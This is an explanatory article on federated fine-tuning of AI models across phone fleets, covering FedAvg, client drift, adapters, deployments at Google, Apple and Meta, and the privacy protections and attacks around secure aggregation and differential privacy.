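# Federated fine-tuning of AI models across fleets of consumer devices

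## What is federated fine-tuning, and how does one round work?

Federated fine-tuning adjusts an AI model using data stored on many separate devices, such as phones. The model has already gone through its main training, usually in a data center. Each device briefly trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting change in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to a central server. The server combines the changes from many devices and applies them to the shared model. The raw data, such as typed messages, photos and voice recordings, stays on the devices.

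Federated fine-tuning is a form of federated learning, which also covers training models from scratch. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Phones hold a lot of data that would improve the models on them, but much of it is too private or too large to upload. Text suits the method especially well because the words people type serve as the correct answers for a model learning to predict the next word. Google later used the method in its phone keyboard, Gboard. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines the method more broadly, to include hospitals and banks as well as phones. Any participant that trains on its own data is called a client, and the server that organises the work is called the coordinator.

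### One round

Each round of training starts with the coordinator picking a cohort, the group of clients whose updates it will combine. Phones are usually eligible only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, so that their owners notice nothing. The coordinator sends the cohort the current parameters and a training program. Each client runs some of its examples through the model, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this several times. It then uploads the difference between its final parameters and the ones it received. Once enough clients have reported, the coordinator averages the differences, adds the average to the shared model and starts again with a new cohort.

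Avent and colleagues estimate that a typical phone application has at least a million devices available, uses 50 to 5,000 of them per round, and needs 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. At least 5% of the devices in a round can be expected to drop out partway, for instance because someone unplugs the phone. Each phone will probably take part only once in training a given model. The copy it trains is disposable, and the phone's owner keeps using the old model until the company has tested the new one and released it through an ordinary software rollout.

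The standard pooling rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg:

w(t+1) = w(t) + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · (wₖ − w(t))

Here w(t) is the list of the shared model's parameters at the start of round t, and wₖ is client k's list after local training. Client k has nₖ training examples, the whole cohort has n, and Σₖ is the sum over the clients in the cohort.

If one client has 100 examples and another has 300, then n is 400 and their weights are 1/4 and 3/4. If training moves a parameter from 2.00 to 2.40 on the first client and from 2.00 to 1.80 on the second, the weighted average change is 1/4 × 0.40 + 3/4 × (−0.20) = −0.05, so the new shared value is 1.95. An unweighted average would have raised it to 2.10. The coordinator calculates the weighted average for every parameter in the model. Because users with more examples have more influence on the result, designers may limit how much any one user can contribute.

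McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging two neural networks produces a network that works, using small models that recognise handwritten digits. When the two models had started from different random parameters, the average performed badly. When they had started from the same parameters and then trained on different data, the average did better on the full dataset than either model. In FedAvg, all clients likewise start each round from the same parameters, w(t).

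### Why clients take several steps before reporting

A simpler scheme would have each client compute one step and upload it immediately. The weighted average of those steps equals one step on the cohort's combined data, but this scheme needs a great many rounds. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at one megabyte per second or less, while computation on an idle, charging phone was a negligible burden by comparison. An upload is the same size however many steps the client takes, so FedAvg has each client take many steps and send their combined result.

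In simulation, FedAvg needed far fewer rounds than the single-step scheme. With 100 clients holding evenly mixed handwritten digits, the single-step scheme took 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, while FedAvg with 1,200 local steps per round took 18. Part of the gain required no extra passes over the data. Clients that made one pass per round, as in the single-step scheme, but adjusted the parameters after every ten examples reached the same accuracy in 34 rounds. For a next-word model trained on the public posts of more than 500,000 authors, FedAvg cut the rounds needed to reach the target accuracy from 820 to 35.

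### Why clients with different data drift apart

In a second version of the digit experiment, most clients held examples of only two digits. The best FedAvg setting needed 173 rounds, still fewer than the single-step scheme's 483, but another FedAvg setting, with five local steps per round, needed 1,000.

Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, call the cause client drift. Each client's steps lead toward the parameters that suit its own data, and the average of those parameters is generally not the best choice for everyone's data together. For example, if a model has a single parameter w, and its loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is w² on one client and 9(w − 10)² on the other, the clients' own best values are 0 and 10. If both train until they reach those values, the average is 5, but the value that minimises the two losses together is 9, because the second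 client's loss rises much more steeply. If each had taken one small step instead, the average would have followed the combined slope toward 9. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that drift can slow FedAvg even when every client takes part and uses all its data at each step, so more clients or cleaner measurements do not solve the problem.

Data differ between phones in ways that cause this. People follow the same phrase with different words, favour different emoji and type very different amounts. Phones also tend to charge at night, so the devices available at a given hour come disproportionately from certain longitudes. *SCAFFOLD* introduced a correction in which each client keeps a running estimate of how far its own direction departs from the average and subtracts the difference. The client has to store this estimate between rounds, which is of little use when most phones take part once.

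It is still unclear how much drift matters in practice. In the usual analysis, set out in *Latent Information Sharing for Accelerating Federated Learning* (2026), drift worsens as clients take more local steps. In experiments, however, more local steps often speed up training. *Why Federated Optimization Fails to Achieve Perfect Fitting?* (2025) attributes this mismatch to overly pessimistic assumptions in the theory. McMahan and colleagues had already seen one such case when they treated each speaking role in Shakespeare's plays as a client. FedAvg's advantage was far larger on that uneven data than on a shuffled version, perhaps because a few roles had many lines to learn from.

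The evidence for fine-tuning in particular is encouraging. *Where to Begin?* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared random and pre-trained starting points on four standard federated datasets. Starting from a pre-trained model shortened training and reduced the harm from differences between clients.

### How training differs from running a model

Running a finished model is called inference. It consists of a forward pass, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights (most of the model's parameters) and sends the result to the next layer. The device can discard most of these intermediate results, called activations, as soon as the next layer has used them.

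Training starts with the same forward pass, then compares the output with the right answer to get a loss. A backward pass then works through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for each weight, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The backward pass takes roughly twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, and the device has to keep the activations for it. Finally, a rule called the optimizer turns the gradients into changes to the weights. Common optimizers also store an optimizer state, which is two extra numbers per parameter that summarise recent gradients.

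A phone that runs a model comfortably may not have enough memory to train all of it. A model with one billion parameters occupies about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. *MobileFineTuner* (2025) cites a rule of thumb that training a model of this size takes 16 gigabytes, while a typical phone in 2025 has 4 to 16 gigabytes of memory.

For related reasons, training and inference suit different chips. Inference tolerates low-precision numbers, often 8-bit integers, and a chip built around them saves a lot of energy. Training needs finer precision because it adds up many tiny corrections. If a weight can change only in steps of 0.01, a correction of 0.0001 rounds to zero and is lost. The backward pass also uses operations that an inference chip or its software may not support. Data center operators have begun to use separate chips for the two jobs. In April 2026 Google announced one processor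 for each. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* describes the training chip as having more raw computing throughput and faster links to neighbouring chips, and the inference chip as having more memory bandwidth. Both can run either workload, but each is more efficient at its own. In a phone, where memory and software support are more limited, a chip designed for inference may be unable to run training at all.

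### Adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, greatly reduces the number of parameters trained during fine-tuning. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed freezing the original weight matrix W and adding the product of two small matrices, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small and fixed in advance. Training changes only A and B, which together form the adapter. B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before.

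A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has 4,194,304 parameters. At rank 8, B and A have 16,384 each, or 32,768 in total, which is about 0.8% of the original count. At two bytes per parameter, the upload for this matrix shrinks from 8.4 megabytes to 66 kilobytes.

Adapters reduce a phone's network traffic far more than its memory use. The phone no longer needs gradients or optimizer state for the frozen weights W, but it must still hold W in memory and run the backward pass through it. When Hu and colleagues applied LoRA to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, while training memory fell only from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

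Freezing W also makes it easier to train on a modern phone's neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for the matrix multiplications of inference. Earlier systems for training language models on phones left this chip idle. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) describes a system that runs the frozen matrices on the NPU in both the forward and backward passes, while the phone's main processor handles the small adapter and its optimizer state.

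In the simplest federated version, clients upload A and B and the coordinator applies FedAvg to each, although averaging them separately does not give the average of their products. Adapters are also more sensitive to drift. In a comparison in *A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), light methods of this kind fell further behind full fine-tuning as the clients' data grew more different. This makes the result on pre-trained starting points somewhat less reassuring.

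### Neighbouring kinds of training

Several other arrangements involve phones, scattered hardware or both, and discussions of AI policy often run them together.

| Kind of training | Where the arithmetic happens | What the machines pool | Who coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-device federated learning | Thousands to millions of consumer devices | Updates from each user's data | Usually one company |
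| Cross-silo federated learning | Servers of some 2 to 100 institutions | Updates from each institution's data | A server the institutions agree on |
| On-device personalization | One user's device | Nothing | No one |
| Distributed training | Several data centers far apart | Updates from the developer's data | The developer |
| Decentralised training | Graphics cards that many parties contribute over the internet | Updates from a common dataset | An organising group, or in the ideal case no one |
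| Central training of adapters for phones | A data center | Nothing from the phones | The model's maker |

Federated learning uses the same mathematics across institutions and consumer devices, but the two settings have little else in common. An institution's server is nearly always available and can store state between rounds, so methods that rely on this, such as *SCAFFOLD*, are practical there. A method's success among twenty hospitals is therefore weak evidence that it will work on twenty million phones.

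On-device personalization changes only one person's copy of a model. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), for example, reports fine-tuning a language model with three billion parameters on a phone. The researchers deliberately pooled nothing, because the updates that federated learning sends off a device can sometimes be used to reconstruct the data behind them.

People often use "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably, but Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish them by who controls the training. Distributed training spans several distant sites under one coordinating entity, as when a large developer links its own data centers. Decentralised training runs on hardware that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. They cite INTELLECT-1 as an example, one of the first models of around 10 billion parameters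 trained on graphics cards on different continents, though they add that no such project had yet eliminated central coordination entirely. These projects limit communication much as FedAvg does. The machines training INTELLECT-1, for example, synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

Federated learning on phones falls somewhere between decentralised and distributed training. Many people own the hardware, as in decentralised training, but a single company chooses the clients, writes the training program and decides whether to release the result, which is closer to distributed training. Federated learning is also meant to make use of data that its owners would not hand over, whereas decentralised projects mainly seek computing power.

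The meaning of "federated" is shifting. *Federated Learning in Practice*, by Daly, Eichner and colleagues at Google (2024), proposes defining it by the control that users keep over their data, wherever the processing happens. Under that definition, training on secured servers in a data center would also qualify. The older sense, in which training happens on the device itself, is the one that raises a difficulty for regulators.

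Training a leading language model has so far required large computing sites. Kryś and colleagues point out that these sites are attractive targets for AI governance because they are easy to detect and few companies own them. Several regulatory schemes set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which a developer takes on legal duties. Regulators can check the amount used most easily when the machines are in one place. Rules focused on large computing sites are based on the assumption that the training that matters happens there. But phones now ship with chips built for running AI models, and their makers can already send them a training program overnight. Could a company use these phones to change a model that millions of people rely on, without the training passing through a site that a regulator oversees?

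## What have companies trained on their users' devices?

Google, Apple and Meta have all trained models on their users' phones and published how they did it. Google's accounts are the fullest, and most are about Gboard, a keyboard app with more than a billion installs by 2018. The models are small, and each does a narrow job inside an app, such as suggesting the next word or detecting a spoken trigger phrase.

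### The first keyboard models

One of Gboard's earliest federated models was built to improve the search queries the keyboard suggests, which relate to what someone is typing. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes how Google trained, tested and deployed the model.

Google tried next-word prediction the same year. Until then Gboard had used an n-gram model, essentially a table of how often short word sequences occur, with 1.25 million sequences for English. *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018) tests replacing it with a recurrent neural network, which processes a sentence one word at a time while keeping a summary of the earlier words. The network had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, represented each word by 96 numbers and used a single layer of 670 units. It had 1.4 million parameters, more than two thirds of them in the word representations, and took up 1.4 megabytes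 on a phone. Google kept it small because users expect a keyboard to respond within about 20 milliseconds and a larger model would drain the battery.

The training ran on North American phones with at least 2 gigabytes of memory. Each round needed 100 to 500 updates, and the average phone trained on about 400 sentences. The network stopped improving after 3,000 rounds, which took four to five days and covered 600 million sentences from 1.5 million phones. Google also trained the same network on a server, using 7.5 billion sentences from people who had agreed to share snippets of what they typed in Google's apps. It then compared both versions with the old n-gram model.

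| Measure | N-gram model | Network trained on a server | Network trained on phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suggestion correct, on the shared snippets | 13.0% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| First suggestion correct, on text stored on phones | 12.5% | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| First suggestion correct, in live use | 5.24% | 5.76% | 5.82% |
| Suggestions tapped, in live use | 2.13% | 2.36% | 2.35% |

The live figures are lower partly because they include times when someone opens the keyboard but types nothing. Most of the improvement came from replacing the n-gram model with a neural network, and the server-trained version achieved nearly all of it. Training on phones raised live accuracy by a further 1% in relative terms and made no measurable difference to how often people tapped a suggestion. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions used different optimizers as well as different data.

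Still, training on phones matched training on the server with about a twelfth as many sentences, probably because the text on phones was closer to what people type. The shared snippets were cut to a few words and came only from Google's apps, while the phones held full-length text from other apps too. But training on phones was slower. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, estimated that it took roughly seven times as long as training the same model in a data center.

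Google also tried the method on other keyboard tasks. The network in *Federated Learning for Emoji Prediction in a Mobile Keyboard* (2019) chooses among 100 emoji, and Google first trained most of it to predict words, also on phones. *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019) deals with words missing from the keyboard's dictionary, using a model that predicts a word letter by letter. On users' phones, the right letter was among the model's top three predictions 55.8% of the time. In *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models*, Google trained a neural network on phones and then converted it on a server into an n-gram model, which runs faster. It tested the resulting models on tens of millions of keyboard users in American English and Brazilian Portuguese.

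### The keyboard models Google launched

By 2023 Google had trained and launched more than twenty Gboard language models with federated learning. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes one group that suggests the next word and another that improves autocorrection by re-ranking candidate words while the user is still typing a word. A feature that completes longer phrases reuses the next-word models.

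The network had hardly changed since 2018. It still had one layer of 670 units and represented each word with 96 numbers. Models with vocabularies of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 words had 2.4, 4.4 and 6.4 million parameters. The growth came almost entirely from the vocabulary and from storing separate word representations for input and output. The recurrent layer that processes the sentence stayed at roughly half a million parameters. Outside researchers extracted the next-word model from the app and found the same 670 units and a dictionary of 9,502 words (*Two Models are Better than One*, 2022).

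The 2018 network began with random parameters, but Google pre-trained the later models on public web pages before sending them to phones, so their training there was federated fine-tuning in the strict sense. In a test on British English, pre-training reduced the federated training needed by about 1,000 rounds.

Google also made the cohorts much larger, with a target of 6,500 phones per round. A few hundred would have been enough for accuracy, but larger cohorts allow stronger privacy guarantees. The table gives results for six of the next-word models. Each change is relative to the model Gboard used before.

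| Language and country | Estimated phones available | Rounds | Suggestions users picked | Accuracy | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, Germany | 3.24 million | 930 | +8.28% | +12.49% | N-gram |
| English, UK | 2.38 million | 980 | +3.26% | +7.72% | N-gram |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 530 | +3.99% | +7.82% | N-gram |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 million | 1,900 | +0.29% | +0.48% | Neural network |
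| English, US | 13 million | 2,800 | −0.39% | +0.11% | Neural network |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 3,600 | +0.18% | +0.29% | Neural network |

As in 2018, users noticed a difference mainly where a neural network replaced an n-gram model. Where Gboard already had a neural network, the new one performed about the same, and Google launched it for its privacy guarantee. In all seven languages and regions tested, people using the re-ranking models changed 0.7% to 2.0% fewer words and typed 0.3% to 0.8% faster.

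These runs took longer than the 2018 trial, partly because Google limited how often a phone could take part. In Spain a phone had to wait 144 hours between contributions, and at least 526 rounds passed in that time. At that pace, 1,900 rounds would take about three weeks.

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, count more than thirty launched models by February 2024, in at least seven languages and fifteen countries. A new model for Brazil took 14 days to train and used more than 12,000 phones in each of 2,000 rounds. No phone could take part more than twice, so these contributions, at least 24 million in total, must have come from at least 12 million phones. The number of phones had grown about eightfold since the 2018 trial, while the models had grown about two- to fivefold in size.

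### How Google's system works

Bonawitz and colleagues describe the system behind these models. By 2019 it had been running for more than a year. An app such as Gboard keeps a store of examples on the phone and registers it with Google's training software. Android starts this software only when the phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. If that changes, for example when the owner picks up the phone, the software aborts and frees the memory.

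An eligible phone contacts the coordinator when it is available to train. Tens of thousands of phones may do so within a given time window, and the coordinator typically picks a few hundred of them at random. It gives the others a time to try again. If there are plenty of phones, it spreads these times out so that the phones don't all connect at once, and if there are few, it sets the times close together so that enough phones are present to form a cohort.

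The chosen phones download a training plan that is often about as large as the model. As the phones send back their updates, the coordinator adds each one to a running total in memory without storing it separately.

Between 6% and 10% of the phones drop out during a typical round because of errors, lost connections or a change in their status, and others are very slow. The coordinator therefore invites 30% more phones than it needs, closes the round when enough have reported and rejects the rest. If too few report before the deadline, it abandons the round.

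This wastes a good deal of work. In the logs for one group of phones, 75% of training sessions ended in a successful upload and 2% broke off early. In another 22%, the phone finished training but reported too late for the result to be used.

In 2019 about 10 million phones a day were available to the system across several apps, but no more than about 10,000 took part at any one time. In a group of mostly American phones, four times as many took part at the busiest time, at night, as at the quietest. The benefit of adding phones to a training round shrank after the first few hundred. Bonawitz and colleagues listed this among the main problems still to solve, because far more phones were available than the training method could use well.

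Google tests each training plan before sending it to any phone. Other engineers must review and approve the code, the plan must work in simulation, and its memory use must be safe for the phones that will run it. The plan must also run on every version of the training software it is meant to support, some of them many months old. Even so, through monitoring after the system's release, Google found that some phones were training when they should not have been.

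Once a model is finished, Google evaluates it and runs a live A/B test, in which some users get the new model and others keep the old one. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) adds that engineers may compress the model before releasing it.

The A/B test is also Google's main safeguard against bias in who takes part. The system excludes phones with less than 2 gigabytes of memory, and in some countries most people rarely have the unmetered connection it requires. Bonawitz and colleagues had not seen this bias produce a worse model. But an average over all users can hide worse performance for some of them, which Meta later measured.

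### Meta's alternative to rounds

In Google's synchronous design, all the phones in a round start from the same version of the model, and the coordinator waits for enough of them before moving on. Meta's Papaya system can also train asynchronously, without rounds. In *Papaya*, Huba, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) tested it by training a next-word model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. The phones had to meet the same three conditions as Google's, and each had at most four minutes to train.

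Under asynchronous training, a phone downloads the latest model, trains it, and uploads its update as soon as it finishes. Another phone immediately takes its place. The coordinator changes the shared model each time it has collected a set number of updates (100 in the main experiments), while more than a thousand phones continue to train.

The drawback is that some updates are out of date when they arrive. Suppose a phone starts with version 40 of the model and uploads its update when the coordinator has reached version 43. The coordinator weights the update according to how stale it is, here three versions, and, as in FedAvg, the number of examples the phone trained on.

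Huba and colleagues compared this method with two synchronous ones. One waited for every phone in the round, while the other selected 30% more phones than it needed and dropped the slowest, as Google does. The table shows the results after a million updates. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. The last column covers users at the 99th percentile for amount of training data on their phones.

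| Method | Hours | Perplexity, all users | Perplexity, users with the most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, waiting for every phone | 130.6 | 68.4 | 47.8 |
| Synchronous, dropping the slowest | 18.6 | 73.0 | 73.2 |
| Asynchronous | 18.3 | 57.3 | 38.5 |

Dropping the slowest phones cut training time by a factor of seven but made the model much worse for the people who type the most. The slowest phones are often those with the most examples, so dropping them removed a disproportionate share of heavy users' data. Waiting for every phone avoided this bias, but training times varied by a factor of more than 100, so a round with 1,000 phones lasted 21 times as long as the average phone needed.

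Asynchronous training also made better use of extra phones. When Meta doubled the number of phones training at once in the synchronous system, from 1,300 to 2,600, training time fell by only 17% while communication rose by 73%. With many phones training at once, the asynchronous system reached the same accuracy about five times faster than the synchronous one, with roughly an eighth of the communication. About half of the speed-up came from changing the shared model more often, and the rest came from keeping the slow phones' updates.

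Meta ran the synchronous method on its own system, so it did not test Google's system directly. Huba and colleagues also measured only training speed and prediction error, whereas Google had tested whether people used the suggestions. Google chose the synchronous method because the privacy methods it wanted to use generally needed a fixed group of phones in each round. Meta had to design a new form of secure aggregation that worked without a fixed group.

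In 2024 Daly and colleagues at Google described similar difficulties with synchronous training. They wrote that phones that have to wait for a round to form are more likely to drop out, and that the many deadlines and thresholds made faults hard to trace. In their experience, federated learning across phones is "often possible but seldom easy".

### Speech, text selection and message replies

Outside the keyboard, Google has used federated learning to recognise the phrase that wakes a voice assistant. In *Production federated keyword spotting via distillation, filtering, and joint federated-centralized training*, Hard, Partridge and colleagues (2022) had to make up for the lack of labels showing whether a recording contained the phrase, a problem that barely arises in next-word prediction.

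The team used distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, and filtered out unreliable examples using signals from people's behaviour. The phones also lacked some kinds of audio, so the team combined training on phones with training on centrally held data. The resulting model did better in live tests. It is a mixed case because part of its training took place centrally.

Daly and colleagues list several other uses at Google, including the Android feature that predicts how much text a user wants to select, suggested replies in Android's messaging app, and improvements to Pixel phones.

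### What Apple pools and what stays on the phone

Apple wanted to adapt speech recognition to each user without collecting the personal data that this requires. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that Apple first used to test and tune personalization on phones. Apple later added federated learning of neural networks.

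Apple uses a method it calls federated tuning, which pools test scores instead of changes to a model's parameters. A personalization algorithm has a few settings that are the same for everyone, such as how quickly an old news article loses its appeal. Each phone tries many combinations of settings on its owner's data and reports how well each one worked. Apple's server uses these scores to choose a narrower range of settings to try next. The data and the personalized results never leave the phone. The algorithm still behaves differently on each phone because it works with that person's data.

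Apple used this method to rank news in its Stocks app. The phones checked whether a given combination of settings would have predicted which articles the user opened, and thousands of phones returned millions of scores in each iteration. One run tuned six settings in six iterations and reduced the prediction error by 86%. Another tuned eleven settings in 42 iterations, with a stricter definition of reading an article, and reduced the error by 23%. In live tests, the two raised the number of articles viewed per day by almost the same amount, 1.98% and 1.87%, so a large improvement on stored data was a poor guide to how much users' behaviour would change.

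Apple's speech system had about 30 settings that controlled how each phone built a personal vocabulary from sources such as contacts, search history and frequently visited places. The phones had no correct transcripts to test against, so they estimated the error rate from the recogniser's confidence in each word. These estimates were noisy, so Apple needed about 100,000 recordings to get a stable average.

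To measure the benefit, Apple asked people to transcribe a sample of requests to its assistant in which the phone's recogniser had changed the server's result. Among the 1,504 requests that contained words from the user's personal vocabulary, the share of wrong words fell from 24.4% to 20.1%. These requests were only about 3.9% of the total. The improvement includes the benefit of having a personalised recogniser at all, so it does not measure the contribution of federated tuning alone.

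When Apple trains a neural network across phones, it pools parameter changes, much as Google does. It has trained its predictive keyboard this way, as well as the model that detects Siri's trigger phrase. Each phone adds random noise to its update and encrypts the result before sending it. Apple's server stores the encrypted updates for a time, then decrypts and averages them in memory.

Apple uses only phones whose owners have opted in to data collection, and the phones must meet the same conditions as Google's. Apple's selection process is simpler than Google's. Each phone downloads a list of tasks and picks one at random, with odds that Apple sets in advance, so the phones do not have to be connected at the same time. Owners can check their phone's privacy settings to see what it has sent.

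Google has also used its system to test personalization. Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019) had phones fine-tune their own copies of a shared model, then used the federated system to measure whether each copy had improved. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* reports that a significant fraction of users benefited. The test was partly meant to find users whose models got worse with personalization, which a company cannot easily do if it never sees the personalized copies.

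### How large the models have been

Google has repeatedly used training on phones to change software that millions of people rely on, but the models are tiny by current standards. The largest Gboard model that Xu and colleagues describe has 6.4 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as a one-billion-parameter language model.

In October 2024 Daly and colleagues wrote that federated systems in practical use could reliably train only models with millions of parameters. They put the practical limit on phones at about 10 to 20 million, because of network and device constraints. Communication had long been a major concern, but by then the phones' memory and computing power had become the main bottleneck. Daly and colleagues expected that adapters could raise the limit somewhat, but still considered models with billions of parameters out of reach.

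Daly and colleagues had a reason to stress the old system's limits, because they were arguing for a new one. But they had also run the old system for years, and the other published figures fit their estimate. Bonawitz and colleagues designed the 2019 system for updates of up to tens of megabytes. At four bytes per parameter, an update to a 6.4-million-parameter model takes about 26 megabytes before compression. Huba and colleagues tested Papaya's secure aggregation with a 20-megabyte model, which would be about 5 million parameters at the same precision.

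The limit describes what a company could do reliably in 2024 across a large and varied fleet, but individual phones can handle far more. The three-billion-parameter model that researchers fine-tuned on a single smartphone is 150 times as large as the top of the range. A production system has to work unattended on millions of phones, many of them old or slow, and finish before their owners need them again.

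Google has since moved some of this work off the phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a new system that was already training models for Gboard. Phones encrypt their training examples and upload them, and the training happens on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, protected parts of a processor that can prove which program they are running. One reason for the change, according to the paper, is that computing updates on phones had limited the size of the models.

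## What do secure aggregation and differential privacy hide, and what do they cost?

Keeping raw data on a phone does not by itself make it private, because the update the phone uploads can reveal the data. Companies have two main protections against this. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates to the coordinator. Differential privacy puts a mathematical bound on how much one user's data can affect the released model, which limits how much anyone can learn about that user from the model.

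### Why raw updates are not private

Training data is especially easy to recover from a next-word model. The model's last layer has an adjustable number, called a bias, for each word in its dictionary. When a phone trains on a sentence, the biases for the words in that sentence generally move in one direction and the other biases move in the opposite direction. Anyone who has the model from before and after training can subtract one set of biases from the other to see which words were in the sentence.

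In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith tried this on the model they had extracted from Gboard. They trained it on the sentence "learning online is not so private". Of the 9,502 biases, only the six for those words moved in the direction that indicates a word was in the training text. To recover the word order, they had the updated model write sentences using only the recovered words, then ranked the sentences by how much training had raised their likelihood. They consistently recovered the words with high accuracy from updates based on 16 to 256 short text messages. They recovered the sentences more accurately the longer the simulated phone had trained.

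Suliman and Leith tested their attack on a public collection of text messages, not updates from real Gboard users. But a coordinator has everything the attack requires, and they noted that Gboard was not using secure aggregation at the time. Their attack assumes an "honest-but-curious" coordinator, which follows the rules but studies what it receives. *TIGER* (2026) points out that a malicious coordinator could also alter the model it sends out so that the updates leak more, but that clients that can inspect the model may notice.

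### How secure aggregation works

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a protocol for phones that hides each update with random numbers called masks. Every pair of clients agrees on a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel when the coordinator adds up the uploads.

Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 5, 8 and 2, and the arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 123 becomes 23 and −133 becomes 67.

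| Client | True value | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +37 | +81 | | 23 |
| B | 8 | −37 | | +54 | 25 |
| C | 2 | | −81 | −54 | 67 |
| Total | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 115, which becomes 15 |

The coordinator learns that the total is 15. It cannot infer anything about A's value from A's upload of 23, because a random mask could have turned any value into 23.

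A real update contains millions of numbers, and each needs its own mask. To avoid exchanging such long lists, each pair of clients agrees on a short random seed, which both expand into the same list of masks. The coordinator relays the messages that set up the seeds but cannot work out the seeds from them.

Phones that drop out make the protocol more complicated. If C loses its connection before uploading, the uploads from A and B add up to 48 instead of 13, because the masks they shared with C no longer cancel. To prepare for this, each client splits its secret key into pieces at the start and gives one to each of the others. A large enough group of clients can rebuild the key, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. The coordinator collects pieces of C's key from the remaining clients, recomputes the masks 81 and 54, and removes them. That leaves 48 − 135 = −87, which wraps around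 to 13.

But C may only be slow. If C's upload arrives after the coordinator has rebuilt C's masks, the coordinator can remove them and read C's value. To prevent this, each client adds another mask that it shares with no one, and splits the seed for that mask into pieces as well. The other clients release their pieces of C's key if C has dropped out, or their pieces of the extra seed if C has reported, and an honest client never releases both.

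A dishonest coordinator could still try to get both by telling some clients that C had dropped out and others that it had not. To prevent this, the stronger version of the protocol has clients sign a common list of who reported. It also needs a trustworthy register of clients' identities, because a coordinator that invented every client but one could work out the real client's update from the total. Suliman and Leith object that in practice the company running the coordinator also runs the register, so users still have to trust that company.

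### What secure aggregation costs

Secure aggregation adds only modest computation and communication on the phones' side. With 1,000 clients each sending 100,000 numbers, Bonawitz and colleagues measured under two seconds of computation per client. With about a thousand clients each sending a million numbers, the protocol multiplied each client's communication by 1.73.

The server takes much longer when more clients drop out. In the test with 1,000 clients, it took about 5 seconds when every client finished, 181 seconds when 10% dropped out and 414 seconds when 30% did. For each missing client, the server must regenerate a separate list of masks for each remaining client. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies this step as a major obstacle to using the protocol with many clients.

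These times come from a prototype running on a single processor thread, and a company could spread the work over many machines. But the work grows in proportion to the update's size, and even the smallest Gboard model Google described in 2023 has 24 times as many parameters as the test used. A dropout rate of 10% is also within the normal range for Google's system.

Google has used secure aggregation when training Gboard's next-word models for American English and for Spanish in Spain. Xu and colleagues found that training was "notably slower" with it, and had difficulty combining it with the large cohorts that differential privacy requires.

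### What the sum can still reveal

Secure aggregation hides who contributed what, but not the total. If the total shows that someone typed an unusual name or a password, the coordinator learns that name or password, though not who typed it. The updated model can also expose this information to everyone who receives the model.

Researchers have become better at extracting text from pooled updates. *SOMP* (2026) describes a method for separating the text mixed together in a language model's pooled updates, with its largest gains on longer texts and larger batches. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, November 2026) showed that another client can extract text without access to the coordinator. A client that takes part in successive rounds sees the shared model before and after an update. It can calculate the average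 update from the difference, then subtract its own contribution.

The attacker generates candidate sentences and checks whether the average contains the update each sentence would have produced. After confirming a sentence, the attacker subtracts its effect, which makes the remaining ones easier to find. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered up to 80.2% of the other clients' sentences word for word, with no false matches. Secure aggregation would not prevent this attack because it needs only the average.

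Shrikanth and colleagues tested a setting that favoured the attacker. Each client computed a single step, every client trained the whole model, and nobody added noise. The averages also covered a limited amount of text, at most four tokens (words or parts of words) for every number in the list the model uses to represent a token. That list typically contains a few thousand numbers, so a cohort of several thousand phones would normally pool much more text than they tested. But a large cohort doesn't guarantee privacy, especially as these attacks improve.

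### How differential privacy limits one user's influence

Differential privacy compares two training runs that are identical except that one leaves out a particular user's data. If the two runs are almost equally likely to produce any given model, nobody can learn much about that user by examining the result. A weaker guarantee covers only one training example at a time, which may not protect someone who types the same address a hundred times. Google's guarantee covers everything on a device, though a person with two phones counts as two users.

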